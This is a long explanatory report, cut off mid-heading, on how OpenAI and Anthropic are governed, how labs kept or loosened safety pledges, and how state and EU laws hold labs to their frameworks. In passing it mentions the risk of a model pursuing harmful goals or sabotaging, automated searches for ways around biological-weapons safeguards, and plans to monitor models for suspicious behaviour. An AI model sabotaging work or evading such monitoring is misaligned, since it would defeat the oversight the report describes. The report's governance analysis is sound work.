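The failed dismissal set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to become a fairly typical public benefit corporation. *November Update*, by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, notes that the nonprofit would have been a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety or security.

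OpenAI could not simply carry this out, because the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based, had authority over the nonprofit's assets, the most valuable of which was control of OpenAI. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring went through on 28 October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the new public benefit corporation, and investors' profits are no longer capped.

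OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware issued a separate statement of its conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) counts 20 concessions in the two documents. The main ones are these:

- The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
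- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out.
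- The foundation keeps access to the company's research, intellectual property and staff resources, according to Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.
- Senior company staff meet the attorneys general every quarter, and foundation directors meet them twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its powers.

The second condition is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty. But it applies only to safety and security, and OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT a few months later. The conditions also bind OpenAI in a way the 2018 charter does not. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general made their approval depend on them and reserved the right to go to court.

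Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes one critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try to impose its judgement in November 2023, which Weissman overlooks, but it lost, so the episode hardly helps OpenAI's case.

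OpenAI has since separated the two boards slightly. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. The two appointments appear to satisfy the condition that the boards have separate directors.

A release also goes ahead unless the committee acts to stop it. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough. The tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies like this do not have to make very much public, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the committee had ever objected in private.

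Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes from its contract and does not depend on the charter. Fortune (2025) reported that the contract gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued the company and Altman in 2024. He argued that they had abandoned the charitable purpose he gave the money for. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit, in which he sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict still stood in early December.

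Musk was a donor who also owned xAI, a rival to OpenAI, so his case is a poor guide to how an ordinary donor would fare. Still, he is one of the richest people in the world, and he won nothing after two years in court. Two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions without a trial. They could threaten to block the restructuring before it happened, and OpenAI needed their cooperation to raise money on the new terms.

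### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and in 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that it did so because benefit-corporation law permits directors to put the public ahead of profit but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. The trust was meant to be "a different kind of stockholder", with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. It holds special Class T shares, which would let it elect a majority of the board within four years.

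Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and trustees have elected their own successors since then. Only one of the original five, the global-health expert Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026. The other members were Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and the latest appointee (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*); Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Richard Fontaine, a national-security specialist. One seat was vacant. Christiano, an original trustee, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

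Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, confirms that the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven). The seven co-founders received a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Outside investors had previously chosen one of those three, so the listing moved power from investors to founders.

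The trust does not fully control one of the four board seats that give it a majority, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. If the committee and the employees both opposed the trust, it could count on only three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders, and control of the board would depend on the disputed seat.

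A trust can also lose its board majority by being slow to fill a seat. In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was empty, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. The LessWrong user loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the rules then in force.

### Changing the trust, and what is still secret

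Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and has always kept a way to undo it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to change it. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can also act without the trustees, as a "failsafe", and the required majority grows over time.

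The strength of the trust depends heavily on the share of shareholder votes needed to abolish it, which Anthropic did not give when it announced the trust. If 60% were enough, a few large investors might be able to abolish it quickly, whereas a threshold of 95% would let almost any sizeable shareholder block the move. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that anyone who read the agreement would see at once that the trust had no real power. Its argument did not depend on bad faith, because it is easy to write an agreement that fails to restrain people with huge sums at stake.

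Some of the trust's terms stayed secret until the listing. In early October, loops noted that Anthropic's corporate charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic had mentioned only a right to advance notice of such decisions.

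The prospectus disclosed much more about who votes on what. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model.

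Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly fills this gap. Management normally has the final say on a risk report, but the board and the trust must both approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors already pose similar risks. Each can therefore veto a decision based on the argument a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use. However, this veto exists only in a voluntary policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust but without its consent.

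As far as is known, the trust has used its power only to appoint directors. In 2024 it chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent and has since left the board. It later chose Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. All four are experienced executives whom an ordinary company might also have wanted, so the appointments do not show whether the trust would choose someone management disliked.

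### Whether the structures changed decisions

OpenAI's abandoned plan to end nonprofit control is the strongest evidence that a charter can matter. An ordinary start-up could have reorganised its shares without asking any public official. Because OpenAI began as a charity, two attorneys general could make it keep the nonprofit in control and require its directors to put safety ahead of profit. The pledge of nonprofit control survived in a narrower form. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, but the two boards have more members in common than the attorneys general wanted to allow indefinitely. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits altogether.

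Harvard law professor Jesse Fried draws the opposite lesson. He argues that guardians of a mission, such as OpenAI's old board, have hurt both investors and the mission they were supposed to protect. He told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's present directors are "not really constrained any more" than their predecessors were in 2023, and that Altman selected them. On this view, the failed attempt to remove Altman left OpenAI with a more compliant board than it would have had otherwise.

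Fried may be right about the effect of that one attempt, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the structure and how much from the way the directors used it. They gave staff and investors almost no explanation and had no successor ready who could hold the company together. A board with documented reasons might have kept the support of more employees. The new conditions also let the safety committee delay a single model, which is less drastic than dismissing the chief executive. Employees are less likely to resign over a postponed release than over the loss of a popular leader.

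Anthropic's trust has not yet had a public dispute with the company's management, so its promised independence is best described as untested. The lack of conflict is weak evidence either way. Managers may drop plans because they expect the trustees to object, which outsiders would never see, or the trustees may agree to everything. Benefit-corporation status has a more definite effect because it makes lawsuits over costly safety decisions harder for investors to win. The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue if directors neglect the public benefit. Suing would otherwise have required a 2% stake, worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, but $2 million worth of shares is now enough.

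The next serious test of Anthropic's governance may come from its employees. Employees decided the outcome at OpenAI by threatening to leave, and Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote on a seat that could determine control of the board. Anthropic's employees know the models better than most trustees, and many joined because of the company's stated mission. But they also own shares that would probably lose value if Anthropic held back a profitable model.

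## What AI labs did with their safety commitments

Boards and trusts matter most when keeping a safety promise would hurt an AI lab, and labs have already faced that situation several times. Leading labs have promised at various times to test models before release, publish the results, stay out of weapons work or stop training if their safeguards fall behind. They have kept some of these promises but loosened or dropped several that could have hurt them badly.

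### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, is the broadest check so far. It scores 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the White House collected in 2023. Fifteen of the companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

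The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The average on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. One of the 11 is Palantir, but the paper's detailed score sheet gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.

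Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but that score means little because many of them passed by making no audio or image models. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and her co-authors suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the gap partly reflects which companies chose to sign first.

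A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may have done the work privately. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a lab has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

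The study also measures only whether companies' own documents showed that they had fulfilled their commitments by the end of 2024. It cannot show whether they continued to do so under pressure. Google scored 86% on public reporting, with a point for publishing its safety evaluations, but less than three months after that date it released its most capable model without a safety report.

### Google's late report and its weapons pledge

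Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and made it free to users of its Gemini app within days. It had promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety test results, on every significant new public release covered by the commitments. Google published a short report in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, with little on dangerous capabilities, and gave fuller test results later. It said the model had been "experimental" until then and that it had tested the model internally.

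The White House text contained no exception for experimental releases, and a model that millions of people can use is public in the ordinary sense. Google therefore broke this pledge for about three weeks before fulfilling it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating a similar promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. No regulator could fine Google, because both promises were voluntary.

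Google's pledge on weapons lasted much longer. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. For a time it kept the pledge even when that meant giving up business. It let the drone contract lapse, and that October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles.

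On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google withdrew the pledge openly after almost seven years, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.

### OpenAI's computing power and military work

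In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research, over four years, on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a team for this work, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

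If those accounts are right, OpenAI broke the pledge while the team existed. But the pledge was hard to check despite its precise number, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The period also runs until July 2027, and OpenAI now has far more computing power than in 2023, so it could probably still supply the promised amount with a small part of its present capacity.

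OpenAI's usage policies once banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. In January 2024 the company narrowed this pledge without drawing attention to the change, deleting those words in a rewrite that it presented as making the policies clearer. Journalists noticed two days later. OpenAI kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national-security work fitted its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

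Anthropic also works with the military, but it kept two narrower limits under pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use of its models. The company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. These restrictions were part of Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon, which needed the company's consent to remove them. In the same week, Anthropic dropped a different pledge, which it was free to change on its own.

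### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework, meaning a lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

The policy was a set of if-then promises. If tests showed that a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have safeguards ready against that use and against theft of the model, or pause. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but left the higher levels largely undefined. It later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept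 the risks acceptable.

The commitment had an escape clause from the start. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate.

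The original clause applied only if a disaster was approaching, but the new one needed only a competitor with similar technology and weaker safeguards. Leading labs often reach similar capabilities within months of each other, so Anthropic might well have been able to use the clause when a pause became expensive. People who remembered only the promise to pause would have thought it much firmer than it was.

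The changelogs that Anthropic publishes with the policy show how often it has revised the terms.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broader escape clause; up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
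| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general commitment to pause; new safety goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Its trust gains a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
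| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated research; fewer employees must receive the full risk reports |

Version 3.4 was still the newest on 2 December 2026.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The clearest test of the original policy came in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it developed these filters to comply with the policy, and that ASL-3 proved affordable.

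This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The tests were ambiguous, and the company added the safeguards as a precaution, although it could have argued that the model was below the threshold. But the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, and a commercial lab might have built some of these filters anyway.

Anthropic kept its promise on filtering but narrowed its promise on security. Eight days before the release, it changed the standard so that it no longer had to protect the model from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal it. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mostly from large numbers of people tricking the model into helping them, and that the few employees able to steal it added little to the risk. That may be true, but the company eased the requirement just before it first had to meet it.

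### What version 3.0 removed and what it left

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Those measures include protecting the most dangerous models against theft by government hackers, which Anthropic previously required of itself.

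Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections. It also promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

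The situation that worries most people lies between these two, with several labs close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily wait until it has.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments". It also promised regular risk reports on its public models and some that only its staff can use. Anthropic must explain in these reports why it decided to go ahead, and say so if it considers the overall risk high.

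Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge rather than breaking it, since it announced the change and said that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". But its models were approaching some of the thresholds. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing harmful goals, but version 3.0 ended that requirement. On the day it announced the change, Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

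### Whether labs should be able to revise their promises

Anthropic defended the change mainly on competitive grounds. It wrote that if it paused while its rivals continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other labs to act together. By 2026 it had concluded that the American government was more interested in competitiveness, and that Anthropic could not meet some of the highest security standards alone.

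Another argument is that a threshold with serious consequences discourages a lab from admitting that it has crossed it. Suppose tests place a model near the line, and declaring the line crossed would mean stopping for six months. The managers who interpret the tests then have a strong reason to decide that the model is just below it, and the tests are ambiguous enough to allow this. Anthropic reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that this does not prove they are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

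The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Choosing an employer is one such decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. A safety promise can therefore help a lab recruit people long before the lab has to keep it. If employees who joined because of the pause commitment resign, the lab still keeps the work they have done.

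Dropping the pledge also removes a warning signal. If Anthropic had stopped a profitable project because its safeguards were not ready, governments and the public would have had reason to think the danger was serious. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead anyway. They also worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return.

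Williams and Freund nevertheless support the revision on balance, though their first reaction was rather negative. They wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but gave their own views. In their analysis, Anthropic could have kept its pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They thought the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. They had already considered it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest revision to a commitment that the company would not follow in practice.

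Williams and Freund make a good case that open revision is better than quiet neglect, but these may not have been the only choices. Anthropic had kept much of its promise in 2025, and a pledge that is hard to abandon may lead a company to prepare earlier. Williams and Freund also suggest firmer promises that Anthropic could have kept with little difficulty, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

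Labs need to be able to revise their safety policies. In 2023 models mostly answered questions in a chat window, but by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks, so the old tests and safeguards could not have covered everything. Several of Anthropic's revisions also made its policy stricter, such as by giving its trust the power to request outside reviews. The problem is that Anthropic decides when to revise the policy and whether to make it stricter or looser.

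The procedure for changing the safety policy could be stricter and still allow revisions. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. When it changed its terms on training data in 2025, existing users had about a month to respond. A similar delay before any weakening of the safety policy would give employees, customers and governments time to object. Anthropic could also require its trust to approve such changes. At present, the board only has to consult the trust.

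### The new policy under pressure

Anthropic has kept some of the promises it made in version 3.0. By April 2026 it had started the ambitious security research projects on its roadmap. In October it reported meeting another goal almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons, and a comparison of that system with outside researchers who were offered rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it. The company also published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, as its schedule required.

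AI that speeds up AI research poses a harder test. If each generation of models helps to build a better one, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the speedup and further acceleration likely.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February. In July it specified that the overall pace of progress must rise. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools only restored that speed, they would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Its reason is that such a trend might continue at the same speed rather than accelerate out of control. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

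In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

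Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an updated share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The public also cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential to avoid helping competitors.

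This declaration fits Anthropic's argument about incentives. The company reported crossing a threshold on uncertain evidence, after removing most of the downside of doing so. But it also had other reasons to disclose this. METR had just published its doubts, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves important facts out of its prospectus. One case is not enough to determine which reason mattered most.

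Anthropic has met the threshold, so it must work towards its roadmap goals. It plans to keep detailed records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It must also systematically assess whether its models behave as intended. It has to pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies. Under the policy in force until February, it would have had to adopt much stronger safeguards, pause or invoke the escape clause.

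According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. No published commitment clearly required this, so it does not count as a kept pledge, but it weakens the prediction that a lab without a pause commitment would never pause. However, halting general releases does not by itself prevent a lab from training stronger models or using them internally, where they could speed up its research.

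### Pause commitments at other labs and the call for a common pace

Other labs also made their promises depend on competitors. In February 2025, Google wrote that it might follow its framework only if other developers adopted similar protections. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included first confirming that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. These conditions make the clause easier to monitor than one OpenAI could use silently, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met them.

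The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed the industry in July 2026. Its seven outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and on a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, even though it had dropped its pause commitment that year.

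The institute is not a neutral judge, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, but readers can check the finding about pause commitments against the labs' own documents. Anthropic's documents show that it withdrew its pause commitment. Google and OpenAI narrowed theirs by adding exceptions for competitors' behaviour.

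By autumn 2026, several lab leaders were asking governments to solve the competition problem. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence, but a legal limit on every lab would leave their relative positions much the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside the labs. It would also limit how quickly labs can use each new model to build the next, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much stronger model. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace.

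Amodei wants democratic governments to manage the pace of AI development and the United States to seek an agreement with China on safety. He considers stopping development neither possible nor desirable. In September he promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees, and it has since begun to do so. This new pledge will remain untested until the evaluators object to something the company badly wants to do.

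In March 2026 Williams and Freund had argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals go some way towards that. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Supporting a law is also much easier than obeying one, and a lab can call for limits on how fast all labs develop AI without slowing down itself. Unless such a law passes, Anthropic can resume general releases whenever it decides that its safeguards have caught up.

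## Laws that hold a lab to its own published policy

California already requires the largest AI labs to publish a safety framework and follow it, although no American law yet limits how fast labs may develop AI. New York will impose a similar requirement from January 2027, and the European Union has had related rules since August 2025. Williams and Freund note that all of these laws built on the labs' voluntary frameworks. Public officials can now penalise a lab that ignores its framework, but the American laws still let the lab write and revise that framework itself.

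### What each law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue of over $500 million the year before. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.

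SB 53 also forbids such a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 had also banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, printed in January (New York State Assembly, 2026), contains no such ban. It creates an office in the state's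 Department of Financial Services that can demand further reports.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this type.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, whatever they have promised. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Labs may use other methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but they cannot opt out of the Act. Most leading American labs signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, though Meta refused. The table describes the duties of a lab that signed.

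| Question | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it cover? | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What must the lab publish? | Its framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk; the regulator gets the full documents |
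| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the code |
| How can it change the framework? | It publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | It records how and why in a changelog, and gives the regulator the full text within five business days |
| Must it give notice in advance? | No | No | No |
| Who enforces? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
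| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

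### What happens when a lab deletes a safeguard

A hypothetical lab with $2 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework to have an outside organisation test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to wait for the results before release. The tests take a month, a competitor is about to launch, and the lab wants to drop the promise.

In California, the lab's dishonest option is to leave the promise on its website and skip the test. That would violate its duty to follow its published framework, and claiming to have followed it would also violate the ban on false statements. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, which the lab takes in as revenue every four or five hours. The fine alone would hardly make the lab wait a month, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and demands for internal documents.

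Alternatively, the lab could delete the promise. It would then have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The lab does not need the attorney general's approval, and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors do not do this" would apparently be enough. The framework must still describe how the lab approaches outside assessment, but read literally, the law would let the lab write that it uses outside assessors only when it sees fit.

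The 30 days start when the lab changes its framework, so it might make the change on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new text weeks later. This would be legally risky, because the old promise would still be on the lab's website and the report due with the model would have to disclose how far outsiders were involved.

New York's rules would lead to nearly the same result. They require the framework to describe "in detail" how the lab handles each subject, which leaves slightly less room for vagueness, and they set a higher penalty for repeated violations.

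A lab that had signed the EU code would find it harder to drop a promise to use independent evaluators. It could delete the promise from its framework, but the code itself calls for independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the lab cannot find anyone qualified. The lab must also keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art", and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. It has to justify that finding to the AI Office in a report on the model that describes how it made the decision.

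Even so, the lab itself defines acceptable risk. The code requires it to set measurable tiers of dangerous capability and explain why they are adequate. How much the code restrains a lab will depend on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence to reject a poor explanation. The drafters recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons for the change on the day the policy took effect, which is more than the statute requires of a lab that weakens its framework.

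### The resemblance to privacy law

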